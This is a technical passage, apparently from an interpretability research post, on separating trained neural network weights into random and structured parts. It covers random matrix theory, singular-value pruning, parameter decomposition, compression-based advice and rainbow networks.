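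The low rank could be due to the tasks having very few inputs and outputs. Schuessler and colleagues therefore also trained an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, with two layers of 256 neurons to judge whether film reviews were positive. Keeping *W*₀ and reducing Δ*W* to rank 10 preserved the final accuracy. When they truncated the whole matrix *W* instead, they needed more than half of the full rank to get close to that accuracy. The network evidently also depends on the random initial weights, so an estimator cannot simply drop them.

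This is good evidence that training can produce simple updates without being forced to, but film reviews are an easy task by current standards. For large language models, the best-known use of low-rank updates is LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the existing weights and trains only a low-rank addition. LoRA works well in many applications, so a low-rank change is often enough to adapt a trained model. However, LoRA imposes the low rank and starts from already trained weights, so we can learn little from it about the change that training makes to a large model's random initial weights.

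### What happens when *W*₀ changes

Schuessler and colleagues tested whether the trained networks relied on their particular *W*₀ by shuffling its entries and leaving Δ*W* unchanged. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the entries, so it is almost the same as drawing a new *W*₀. Performance got much worse in all three tasks, except when the initial connections were very weak.

They explain this with a linear recurrent network that receives a constant input and has to produce a constant output $\hat z$. Its output settles at $w^\top(I-W)^{-1}m$, where *m* holds the input weights and *w* the output weights. Let $B=(I-W_0)^{-1}$, which describes how signals spread through the initial network. To a first approximation, training produces

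$$\Delta W=\frac{\hat z}{\beta^2}\,B^\top w\,m^\top B^\top,\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1-g^2}.$$

Δ*W* has rank one, but *W*₀ appears in it twice, through *B*. The change in the output is $w^\top B\,\Delta W\,Bm$, which contains the factors $w^\top BB^\top w$ and $m^\top B^\top Bm$. In a large network both are close to β, so the output reaches $\hat z$. If we shuffle *W*₀, the new *B* no longer matches the one inside Δ*W*, so both factors drop to about 1 and the output drops to $\hat z/\beta^2$.

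The shuffled network produces 41% of the target output for *g* = 0.6 and under 4% for *g* = 0.9. Simulations of the linear network showed the same trend, but the exact losses differed noticeably from this approximation, especially for large targets.

Δ*W* can have low rank and still depend on *W*₀. In Cui and colleagues' network, replacing *W*₀ did little harm because the spike is the outer product of *a* and *v*, and neither depends on *W*₀. This independence is specific to training the first layer of a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the signals that determine one layer's update pass through the initial weights of other layers.

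### One layer of a deep network

Consider a layer in the middle of a deep network, with *z* = *W*₀*h* and δ as before. To keep the numbers simple, give the entries of *W*₀ a variance of 1/*n* and treat δ as fixed. The gradient with respect to the layer's input is $W_0^\top\delta$, so training the layers below moves *h* by about $-c\,W_0^\top\delta$ for some small *c*, if we ignore the activation function in between. This changes *z* by $-c\,W_0W_0^\top\delta$, where

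$$(W_0W_0^\top\delta)_i=\delta_i\sum_k W_{ik}^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_j\sum_k W_{ik}W_{jk}.$$

The sum of squares in the first term is about 1, so the first term is about $\delta_i$. The second term sums products with random signs, so it behaves like Gaussian noise with variance |δ|²/*n*. The change in *z* therefore has a systematic part, −*c*δ, which reduces the loss by about *c*|δ|².

Replacing *W*₀ in this layer with a new draw, while keeping the changes in the layers below, turns the change in *z* into pure noise. The effect of this noise on the loss is zero on average and typically about *c*|δ|²/√*n* in size, which at width 256 is a sixteenth of the original improvement. Almost all of the improvement from the layers below disappears because they had adapted to the original matrix, and the fraction that disappears grows with the width of the network.

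Theories of infinitely wide networks keep the systematic part. In 2020, Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived general rules for the limit in which a wide network still learns features, unlike in lazy training. Whenever the calculation multiplies a vector by $W_0$, it gives a Gaussian term plus a correction for the vector's dependence on earlier uses of $W_0^\top$. Ba and colleagues' large step scales in the same way as the learning rate in this limit.

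Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan reached a similar description in 2022 with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics. In the limit, each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent sample from one random process. For a network trained on a single example, with updates of $-\frac{\eta}{n}\delta(s)h(s)^\top$ at each step *s*, neuron *i* receives

$$z_i(t)=u_i(t)+\sum_{s<t}\big[R(t,s)-\eta\,C(t,s)\big]\,\delta_i(s)$$

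at step *t*. Here *C*(*t*, *s*) is the average over neurons of the layer's input at step *t* times its input at step *s*, and it also gives the covariance of the Gaussian term $u_i$. The term with η*C* is the effect of this layer's own Δ*W*. The response *R*(*t*, *s*) measures how much the input at step *t* depends on the signal that passed back through $W_0^\top$ at step *s*. In the calculation above, *R* was −*c*. Treating *W*₀ as independent of the updates amounts to setting *R* to zero, and the error this causes does not shrink as the network gets wider.

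*C* and *R* are averages over the process that they help to define, so one guesses their values, simulates the process, recomputes the averages and repeats until the averages match the values used in the simulation. This does not require sampling complete networks, but each table covers every pair of training examples and every pair of steps, so with 100 examples and 100 steps it has 10⁸ entries per layer.

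### How much randomness is left

The same reasoning suggests a way to repair the split. Suppose training has used *W*₀ only once, to compute *z* = *W*₀*h* for an input *h* that does not depend on *W*₀. Given *z*, the matrix has the same distribution as

$$\frac{z h^\top}{|h|^2}+\widetilde W\Big(I-\frac{hh^\top}{|h|^2}\Big),$$

where $\widetilde W$ is a completely new draw. This is exact for Gaussian weights, because what the matrix does to *h* is independent of what it does to any vector at right angles to *h*. Passing δ back through $W_0^\top$ fixes the matrix in one more direction, on the output side. Yang's proofs use this argument repeatedly, once for each multiplication.

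One could therefore move the known terms into the structured component, along with Δ*W*. The remainder would then be random even for someone who knows the whole history of training. But every example in every batch adds another direction along which *W*₀ is known. At width 256 with batches of 36, eight steps can cover all 256 directions, leaving no randomness in the remainder. That count may be too pessimistic, since one can probably infer less about *W*₀ from the finished weights than from a complete record of training.

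The infinite-width theories avoid the problem by assuming that the width goes to infinity while the numbers of examples and steps stay fixed, so the directions already used are always a negligible fraction of the total. They also assume independent initial weights and suitably scaled learning rates. In practice, networks train for many more steps than they have neurons per layer.

The theories' predictions are also annealed averages, taken over networks trained in the same way. A particular network typically deviates from these averages by about 1/√*n*, which is too much for a useful mechanistic estimate. The theories show how to account for the dependence between *W*₀ and Δ*W*, but an estimator would still need to use the actual weights to calculate these deviations.

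### When training removes the initial draw

So far *W*₀ has survived training, with something added to it. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, give conditions under which much of it disappears. They study objectives of the form

$$f(W,b)=\mathbb E_x\big[G(Wx+b)\big]+\lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where *x* is a standard Gaussian input, *b* is a list of trainable constants called biases, *G* is any sufficiently smooth function, and ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The last term is a regulariser, which penalises large weights.

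For Gaussian inputs, an identity called Stein's lemma turns the gradient of the first term with respect to *W* into *HW*, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *f* with respect to *b*. At a minimum, the full gradient (*H* + 2λ*I*)*W* is zero and *H* has no negative eigenvalues. Since λ is positive, *W* must be zero. If the gradient has size at most ρ and no second derivative is below $-\sqrt{K\rho}$, where *K* limits how fast the second derivatives change, the same argument gives

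$$\|W\|\le\frac{\rho}{2\lambda-\sqrt{K\rho}}$$

whenever the denominator is positive. For example, suppose a network has to output 1 whatever its input is. Any weight on the input only adds unwanted variation, and a bias can produce the constant by itself. If the biases are frozen at unsuitable values, the weights have to compensate and do not vanish.

Most tasks depend on the input, but perhaps only on a few directions in it. Tsikouras and colleagues apply the lemma to all the other directions. They prove that the first-layer weights of a smooth network of any size and depth shrink to almost nothing outside the directions that determine the labels, even when the regulariser is arbitrarily weak. In their experiment, a network with two inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons learned a target that depends on one direction, and its initially random weights lined up with that direction.

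This shows a problem with splitting weights into their initial values and the change made by training. Suppose *W*₀ is a 256 × 256 random matrix and the labels depend on two directions, so the trained first layer has a rank of about 2. Then Δ*W* must have a rank of at least 254, because it has to cancel *W*₀ in all the other directions. Δ*W* was supposed to be the structured component, but it is mostly a negative copy of the random one, even though the trained matrix is low rank.

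Shrinking *W*₀ by a single factor before subtracting it would not fully correct for this, because the weights did not shrink equally in all directions. A regulariser multiplies all the weights by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. In the experiment, λ was 10⁻⁵, the learning rate was 1 and training ran for 10,000 steps, so the regulariser alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 18%. The rest of the shrinkage came from the loss and affected only the directions that the task does not use.

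However, the theorem applies near the end of training, and reaching that point can take extremely long. With *K* = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, a ρ of 10⁻⁸ limits the size of the unwanted weights to 10⁻⁴, but the general bound for gradient descent with added noise is on the order of 1/ρ², or 10¹⁶, steps. Convergence was much faster in the small experiment. The proof also requires Gaussian inputs. Later layers don't have them, unlike the first layer, where they are assumed, so *W*₀ may well survive in those later layers even when training runs to the end.

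## Separating signal from noise in trained weight matrices

Subtracting the initial weights requires a saved copy of them. Another approach uses only the trained matrix. It counts features that a random matrix would almost never have as structure and treats the rest as random. Random matrix theory, which physicists developed to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, predicts the properties of random matrices precisely enough to do this.

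### Singular values and the bulk

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W=\sum_i \gamma_i\,\tilde u_i\tilde v_i^\top,$$

where the vectors $\tilde u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the $\tilde v_i$. The numbers $\gamma_i$ are the singular values. An input along $\tilde v_i$ comes out along $\tilde u_i$, multiplied by $\gamma_i$. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights, and keeping the *r* largest pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank *r*.

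In a 1000 × 1000 matrix of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/1000, the squared entries add up to about 1,000. The 1,000 squared singular values have the same sum, so they average about 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, gives the whole distribution of the singular values. Here they form a continuous mass, called the bulk, which fills the range from 0 to 2 with density $\sqrt{4-x^2}/\pi$, and the largest is usually within about 0.02 of 2. For an *n* × *m* matrix with *m* ≤ *n* and entries of variance σ²/*n*, the bulk runs from $\sigma(1-\sqrt{m/n})$ to $\sigma(1+\sqrt{m/n})$. The entries need not be Gaussian.

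### When a signal becomes visible

Now add a signal of strength θ to the noise *N*:

$$W=\theta\,uv^\top+N,$$

where *u* and *v* are unit vectors that do not depend on *N*. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, apply a theorem by Florent Benaych-Georges and Raj Rao Nadakuditi about such sums. For the square matrix above, the threshold is θ = 1. A weaker signal leaves no trace among the singular values. A stronger one produces a spike at θ + 1/θ, and the squared overlap between the true direction *u* and the observed direction $\tilde u$ is 1 − 1/θ².

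| Signal strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap | Share of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 (edge of the bulk) | 0 | 0.06% |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 2.4% |

The spike for θ = 2 appears at 2.5 because the noise inflates it. An input along *v* produces 2*u* plus noise of length about 1, for a total length of about 2.24. The observed direction is tilted slightly towards noise that reinforces the signal, which raises the length to 2.5. Solving 2.5 = θ + 1/θ recovers the true strength, but the singular values can't be used to correct the direction. Subtracting the observed piece $2.5\,\tilde u\tilde v^\top$ therefore removes the signal only roughly. The squared distance between this piece and the true signal is 2.75, compared with a squared size of 4 for the signal itself.

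These formulas describe the limit of very large matrices, but they are accurate at modest sizes. Nishikawa and colleagues simulated signals of strength 2 and 3 in noise matrices as small as 100 × 200, and the average overlaps agreed with the theory to within 0.001.

The signal of strength 0.8 changes a typical entry by about 0.0008, while the noise entries are about 0.03 in size. The signal is still easy to detect if *u* and *v* are known. An input along *v* produces 0.8 in the direction *u*, and the noise contributes only about 0.03 in that direction, so $u^\top Wv$ is 25 standard deviations above its expected value under noise alone. A later layer that reads the direction *u* can easily use the signal. The signal is hidden in the singular values because they come from a search over all directions, and noise alone reaches 2 in some of them. A matrix can therefore be pseudorandom for tests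 based on its spectrum, the full list of its singular values, and still contain a signal that the network relies on.

### Tests on trained image classifiers

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, asked how much of a trained matrix still looks random. They trained several fully connected networks and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They also downloaded three larger classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, pretrained on ImageNet.

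One test uses the gaps between neighbouring singular values, which tend to repel each other in a random matrix. If the gaps are rescaled to average 1, fewer than 1% of those in a random matrix are shorter than 0.1, compared with almost 10% for points scattered independently. The test did not reject randomness at the 5% level in any of the 22 reported layers. A related test, on how much the number of singular values in an interval varies, also gave results close to the prediction for a random matrix.

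Another test checks whether the entries of a singular vector look like Gaussian draws, as they do in a random matrix. For a vector with 512 entries, the standard deviation would be $1/\sqrt{512}$. In the fully connected layers of normally trained networks, Thamm and colleagues found clear deviations only in the vectors for the largest singular values. In a convolutional layer, the vectors for both the largest and smallest singular values deviated, but the matrix was too small for a reliable result.

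Thamm and colleagues say that "most" singular values match the random predictions, but they don't give an overall share. They repeat the claim in a workshop paper, *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2024). The same group's *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) reports that 14.3% of the singular vectors (about 146 of 1,024) deviated from the random prediction in the first hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The deviations began at a singular value of 2.3, close to the end of the fitted bulk at about 2.

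The agreement between these two boundaries is good evidence that something changes there. The gap test is much weaker evidence. Thamm and colleagues also trained networks in three regimes, from lazy training to strong feature learning, and the bulk passed the gap test in all of them. Passing the test therefore cannot show that the bulk contains nothing learned.

### Heavy tails

A random bulk with a few spikes describes small networks best. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) examined the squared singular values of many trained layers. In one layer of LeNet5, a digit classifier from the 1990s, the bulk ended at about 3.5, a few values extended up to 5, and distinct spikes reached about 25. In AlexNet, the bulk had no visible edge. It faded gradually into a long tail in the first fully connected layer, and no Marchenko–Pastur curve fitted the second.

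Martin and Mahoney describe such tails with a power law, in which the density of squared singular values λ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. For AlexNet's three fully connected layers, they fitted α = 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. With α = 2.25, each halving of the threshold multiplies the number of pieces above it by about 2.4, and no threshold is more natural than another. Martin and Mahoney therefore model the signal itself as a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries. They use this matrix to model the correlations that training creates, and do not claim that the individual weights follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

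Martin and Mahoney found that the training procedure affects the shape of a weight matrix's spectrum. When they reduced the batch size from 500 to 2 in a small version of AlexNet, the spectrum went from nearly random to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. They interpret the heavy tail as a sign of good training and expect it in all large, well-trained networks.

Thamm and colleagues dispute the power law. They obtained the same three exponents for AlexNet, to two decimal places, but a goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law in the first two layers. Across four networks, they rejected it in six of eight layers. They agree that the tails are heavy and deny only that a single exponent describes them.

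The exponent has since become a measure of how well a layer is trained. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), users of the WeightWatcher software read values between 2 and 4 as healthy, values below 2 as a sign of overfitting and values above 4 as a sign that the layer is nearly random. *SETOL* (2025) offers a theoretical basis for these measures. The exact shape of the tail matters less for separating signal from noise than the lack of a gap between the tail and the bulk. If the signal continues down to the edge of the bulk, some of it probably lies below the edge, where the spectrum cannot distinguish it from noise.

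Even when the bulk has a recognisable edge, many singular values can lie above it. In a network that Nishikawa and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, 226 of the first layer's 1,024 singular values lay above the edge under one way of fitting the bulk, and 260 under another. Storing the 226 corresponding rank-one components of this 3072 × 1024 matrix takes about 926,000 numbers, or 29% of the original, which is a useful saving but not a short description.

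### Removing the bulk

If the bulk is only noise, a network should work without it. To test this, researchers set the smaller singular values to zero, rebuild the matrix and measure the network's accuracy.

Staats and colleagues could remove about 90% of the singular values in one convolutional layer before training accuracy fell sharply. Nishikawa and colleagues removed the spectral bulk from all layers of a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 and got a test accuracy of 76.3%. Choosing between two fitting methods for each layer gave 76.4% accuracy with 69.2% compression, while an earlier rank-selection algorithm gave 72.6% accuracy with 32.0% compression.

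Removing the bulk can even improve test accuracy. Staats and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some training images, and their networks memorised the wrong labels. With 40% of the labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. Shrinking the large singular values as well, to correct for the inflation caused by noise, brought larger gains of up to 6 points across their experiments. The gains disappeared when they trained networks for much longer than necessary. Staats and colleagues think that signal and noise had by then mixed, leaving no clear boundary between them.

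Some results are less favourable, though. In an MNIST experiment, Nishikawa and colleagues removed the singular values inside the bulk, and accuracy dropped from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the number of errors.

Accuracy is also insensitive to many changes in a classifier's outputs, because the answer stays the same as long as the correct output remains the largest. An estimate of the expected output has no such margin, and setting the bulk to zero removes variance that the expected output depends on.

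### Random-looking weights that matter

Several experiments by the same group show that weights can look random and still be essential. When Staats and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, accuracy on the training set fell sharply once they removed 30% of the singular values, compared with 90% for unshuffled labels. The memorised labels were mostly stored in pieces of intermediate size, whose singular vectors passed the test for randomness. This makes sense because random labels have no pattern for the singular vectors to reflect.

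In lazy training, a layer can learn useful information while its spectrum barely changes. One of Thamm and colleagues' lazily trained networks reached 50.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.2% for normal training, although the spectrum of its second layer was almost the same as at initialisation. Replacing that layer with its initial version reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so training had improved the layer. Thamm and colleagues could detect the change only after subtracting the initial weights, because the difference matrix had deviating vectors at its largest singular values.

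A network can depend on weights that contain nothing learned. An appendix to *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares two networks with the same layer sizes, one trained normally and one trained with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the frozen one 46%. Removing singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers left the normal network at about 50% but reduced the frozen one to random guessing, because its later layers had learned to use the particular random values in the frozen layers.

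Thamm and colleagues consider the extreme case of a student network that learns to copy a random teacher network's weights exactly. The student's weight matrices would pass every test for randomness, even though training determined every entry.

An estimator may still be able to treat the frozen layers as random, as long as it also accounts for how the later layers depend on them. It can treat the student's weights the same way if the teacher is an ordinary random draw. But the memorised labels affect the output on particular images, so an estimator that replaced the parts of the weights encoding them with noise of the same variance could be wrong about those images.

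### Small singular values in language models

Current language models are transformers, which contain attention layers that move information between words and fully connected layers that process each word separately. *Small Singular Values Matter* examines three transformers: BERT, a Pythia model with 410 million weights, and a Llama model with 8 billion. The matrices that determine where attention goes had many large outliers, while the output matrices of the attention layers stayed close to random.

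In several fully connected layers, some singular values also lay below the bulk. This is possible because these matrices are not square, so the bulk's lower edge is above zero. For BERT's 3072 × 768 matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts a bulk from 0.5σ to 1.5σ. Staats and colleagues compared the singular vectors with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. The overlap was high for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and much lower inside the bulk.

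One experiment on Pythia tested whether small singular values matter by sorting each matrix's singular values by size, dividing them into ten equal groups, and removing one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Removing the group with the largest values damaged the model's text predictions most. In the fully connected layers, however, removing the group with the smallest values did more damage than removing groups of intermediate values.

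The signal-plus-noise model does not easily explain singular values below the bulk. Suppose we add $\theta uv^\top$ to a random matrix, with *u* and *v* independent of it. The signal changes outputs only along *u*. Ignoring that direction leaves a random matrix with one row fewer, whose smallest singular value is practically the same. The signal therefore cannot push a singular value below the bulk, however strong it is. A singular value there suggests that training responded to the noise, for instance by cancelling it in some direction, or that it rescaled the random weights instead of adding to them.

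The fit may cause part of the effect. Staats and colleagues set σ from the variance of the whole matrix, including its spikes. If the spikes account for 20% of the sum of squared weights, σ is about 12% too large and the lower edge rises from 0.5 to 0.56, so some ordinary singular values would appear to fall below it. The overlaps and the removal experiment don't depend on the fit, and they support the claim that these directions matter.

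Fine-tuning, further training for a particular task, seems to make the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small values. A simpler explanation may be that the network can adapt to the earlier removal during fine-tuning, but gets no further training after the later one.

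Later work is divided on whether the smallest singular directions hold useful information. *VeFA* (2025) argues that they are unlikely to hold stable, meaningful information, because in three pretrained models the top two-thirds of the singular directions contain over 99% of the squared weight. This argument is weak because a signal can account for very little of the squared weight. The signal of strength 0.8 in the example accounts for only 0.06% of it.

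Direct tests give more reason to keep the small directions. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studies the last matrix of a language model, which turns its internal state into a score for each possible next word. Removing the smallest 20% of directions increased the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing a random 20%. An increase of one nat multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 2.7. Removing directions chosen by their estimated effect on the predictions did less damage than removing random ones, and at most 27% of the chosen directions were among the smallest.

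Studies of the weight changes made by fine-tuning show that the importance of small singular directions depends on the task. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reports that dropping even 5% of the singular values reduced performance on its main benchmarks, yet keeping only 5% was enough to match the average accuracy on 20 smaller tasks. In *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026), removing the smallest directions kept task accuracy but made models rely less on misleading shortcuts in the data, so those directions contained something learned but not useful. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that changes were not concentrated among the smallest or largest singular values, and that restoring all the values from before fine-tuning had a negligible effect. That experiment kept the new singular vectors, so it does not show whether the small directions matter.

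### Choosing components by their effect

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts without ranking them by size. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a more practical version, stochastic parameter decomposition, later that year. The stochastic version writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which need not be orthogonal and can outnumber the singular values.

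A small auxiliary network predicts how important each piece is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and runs the network. Gradient descent adjusts the pieces and the predictions to meet three goals:

- The pieces add up to the trained matrix.
- The random multiplication changes the output as little as possible.
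- The total importance is as low as possible for each input.

If a piece has importance 0 for some input, removing part or all of it should barely change the network's output.

Parameter decomposition can find structure that singular values cannot. For example, one toy network compresses five inputs, few of which are active at once, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its 2 × 5 weight matrix has one column for each input, and training typically arranges the columns as the corners of a regular pentagon. The matrix has only two singular values, which are equal, so any two perpendicular directions are equally valid singular vectors, and they don't identify the individual inputs. Parameter decomposition recovers five pieces, one for each column.

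The method has also recovered the known parts of somewhat larger toy networks, including one that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Later in 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended it to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step mechanism in a toy model and found pieces of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. The toy results are stronger evidence because the correct decomposition is known in advance, while finding some interpretable pieces in a language model does not show that the whole decomposition is right.

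The pieces must add up to the trained weights, so any part of the weights that is unnecessary for every input ends up in pieces whose importance is always close to zero. This remainder need not look random, because the method only requires that removing it makes little difference. That would help an estimator, which could drop the remainder instead of modelling it.

But the method has no category for weights that are both random and necessary. In the network with two frozen layers, it would have to treat most of the frozen weights as important, although an estimator may need only their variance and the fact that they are independent draws. The method also determines importance from sampled inputs. A branch that activates only in 2032 would make no difference on any of those inputs, so it could end up in the remainder, which an estimator would discard.

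### Using a spectrum in an estimate

Computing all the singular values and vectors of an *n* × *n* matrix takes on the order of *n*³ operations. For a layer of width 256, that is about as many as a few thousand sampling runs. An estimation algorithm can then use the results as a list of directions to treat separately, as in the examples with one quadratic direction, and a variance for the rest.

The singular values alone do not determine the expected output. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, output weights +1 and −1, and a first-layer matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). Its expected output is $2/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.80, by the formula for one hidden layer. Rotating the outputs of this matrix by 45 degrees changes both rows to (√2, 0) and the expected output to zero, but leaves the singular values at 2 and 0. The algorithm must therefore also account for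 how the singular vectors line up with the individual neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

A spectrum also describes only one matrix at a time, so it can't show whether two matrices depend on each other. Suppose $W_1$ is the 1000 × 1000 random matrix from the beginning and the next layer's matrix is its transpose, $W_2=W_1^\top$. Each matrix alone passes every test for randomness. But the diagonal entries of the product $W_2W_1$ add up to about 1,000, whereas they would typically add up to about 1 or −1 if the two matrices were independent.

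## Weights as a random draw from a structured distribution

A probability distribution over all the weights at once can describe two matrices that depend on each other. In the last example, one draws $W_1$ from a Gaussian and sets $W_2=W_1^\top$. The distribution is the structured component, and the trained weights should look like an ordinary draw from it, so this split involves no addition or subtraction. The Alignment Research Center sketches this kind of split in its companion post, with the distribution given to the estimator as advice.

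### Counting bits

Code length can be used to choose a distribution between two extremes, the initial distribution, which ignores training, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the actual weights. To send the weights, one can first describe a distribution and then specify which draw from it occurred. With an ideal code, specifying a draw of probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. The best distribution minimizes the combined length of the two parts.

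Take a 256 × 256 weight matrix and measure the weights in units of their usual standard deviation, rounded to the nearest thousandth. If all the weights come from one Gaussian, each takes about 12 bits, or 787,000 bits in total. Now suppose training has left half of the neurons with incoming weights of variance 1.6 and the other half with variance 0.4. The overall variance is still 1, so a single Gaussian still needs 787,000 bits. A separate Gaussian for each group saves

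$$-\tfrac14\log_2(1.6\times0.4)\approx0.16\text{ bits per weight},$$

or about 10,500 bits. The description of the distribution takes 256 bits to say which neuron is in which group, and perhaps 32 more for the two variances. The new code is therefore about 10,300 bits shorter, and finer rounding would add the same amount to both codes.

Splitting each group again according to which neurons happen to have the larger weights would save about 120 bits but take another 256 to describe. The weights count as a typical draw once no further description saves more bits than it uses.

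Some patterns save many bits without harming an estimator. In the two-group example, the weights are still independent with mean zero. If the inputs are independent, the typical correlation between neurons stays near 0.06, and cumulant propagation should work about as well as before.

Suppose instead that all the neurons' weights have variance 128 along one input direction *u* and 1 in every other direction. Describing *u* to 10 bits per coordinate takes 2,560 bits and saves about 18,000. The net saving is of the same order as before, but two neurons now typically have a correlation of about a third, because both respond strongly to the input along *u*. An estimator has to treat that direction separately.

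Some patterns also matter but are too weak to shorten the description of the weights. The signal of strength 0.8 in a 1000 × 1000 noise matrix, which cannot be detected from the singular values, would save about 460 bits if its two directions were known. Describing those directions takes 2,000 numbers, so the shortest code for the matrix leaves the signal out. The directions may take far fewer bits to describe if they also appear in the neighbouring layers, since the description can then refer to those layers. This is another reason to use one distribution for the whole network.

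### Compression and the matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center had already proposed compression as a possible approach to the matching sampling principle (MSP), a conjecture that guides its research. According to the principle, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that can match sampling for any setting of the weights, given suitable advice. The estimator matches sampling if it takes at most a constant factor longer and its squared error is no larger. The advice can be at most about as long as the weights.

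In the version stated so far, the advice could contain the answer. The full version therefore gives the network a second input, the context, which is chosen at random after the advice is fixed. The estimator must be accurate on average over contexts, so the advice must contain information useful for many questions.

The compression approach treats the weights as a computer program. A program is efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it quickly, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. The approach has two steps:

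1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For any other program, let the advice be its compressed form. Check that this really does rebuild the original, and apply the first estimator to the compressed form.

The second step works because the compressed program computes the same function as the original and cannot be efficiently compressed any further. For the first step, the hope is that a method that works for random weights will also work for all incompressible ones, because understanding any structure in the weights that would mislead an estimator should allow a shorter description that unpacks quickly.

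ARC doubts that the approach works exactly as stated. In a footnote to the companion post, it considers a model that first computes a one-way function of its weights, meaning a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. One may then need to compress the function's output instead of the weights.

For example, suppose a model stores only a 256-bit seed, and a generator built like a cipher turns the seed into the weights the network uses. Training tries about a million seeds and keeps one for which the first 20 generated weights are all positive. The generated weights are simple to describe, since the first 20 are positive and the rest are ordinary random draws. But the seed looks like any other 256-bit string. One could save 20 bits by numbering only the seeds with this property, but finding the right seed from its number would take an astronomical amount of time.

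This objection is more serious for the general principle, which covers every architecture, than for the networks in the 2026 paper, which are ordinary MLPs and use their weights directly. Selecting the best of many random networks is a problem for both. The highest average output among a million random networks is typically almost five standard deviations above the mean. For a network with five matrices of width 256, knowing that it was selected this way shortens the code by at most 20 bits out of nearly 4 million, which is not "significantly shorter" by any sensible threshold.

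ARC answers that the advice can include a statement that the weights are unlucky, which the estimator has to accept without verification. In ARC's formulation, requiring verifiable advice would multiply the allowed running time by the length of the weights.

### Rainbow networks

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this idea. In its rainbow model, each neuron's incoming weight vector is an independent draw from a distribution that training has shaped and that all neurons in the layer share. In the Gaussian version, the distribution for layer *j* is described by a covariance matrix $C_j$, which specifies which input directions tend to get large weights, as with the direction *u* above.

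The layers also have to fit together. Two networks trained on the same task from different initial weights don't have matching neurons. In wide networks, however, one network's list of neuron values is often close to a rotation of the other's. The next layer has to rotate its weights in the same way, or it will read the wrong directions. If $A_{j-1}$ is the rotation that lines up a newly drawn layer with a fixed reference network, the next layer's weights are

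$$W_j=G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2},\qquad \hat C_j=A_{j-1}^\top C_j A_{j-1},$$

where the entries of $G_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. The model assumes that layers depend on each other only through these rotations, and that the neurons within a layer are independent once the earlier layers are known.

Guth and colleagues tested the model on CIFAR-10 with scattering networks, a kind of convolutional network. Fixed filters called wavelets detect patterns such as edges, and training determines only how to combine the filters' outputs. They trained a network with seven hidden layers, estimated the covariances from its weights, and then built a new network one layer at a time:

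1. Draw the weights of the first layer from its estimated distribution.
2. Run the training images through both the new layers and the trained network, and find the rotation that best lines up their outputs.
3. Rotate the next layer's covariance to match, draw that layer's weights, and repeat.

At the largest width Guth and colleagues tried, the trained network classified 92% of the test images correctly and the redrawn network 85%, which is almost twice as many errors. Retraining only the redrawn network's final classifier raised its accuracy to 89%. The redrawn hidden weights had not themselves been trained, so most of what the network had learned was evidently in the covariances and rotations. Guth and colleagues also point out that most comparable methods without learned features stay below 83%, but one reaches 90%.

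The match gets worse in narrower networks, and on ImageNet the Gaussian model is inadequate at the widths people use in practice. Some neurons in such networks specialise in recognisable things, which a single Gaussian can't reproduce. Guth and colleagues suggest a mixture of several Gaussians, a more elaborate version of the two groups of neurons above. They attribute part of their success to the fixed wavelets, because learned filters would need other distributions.

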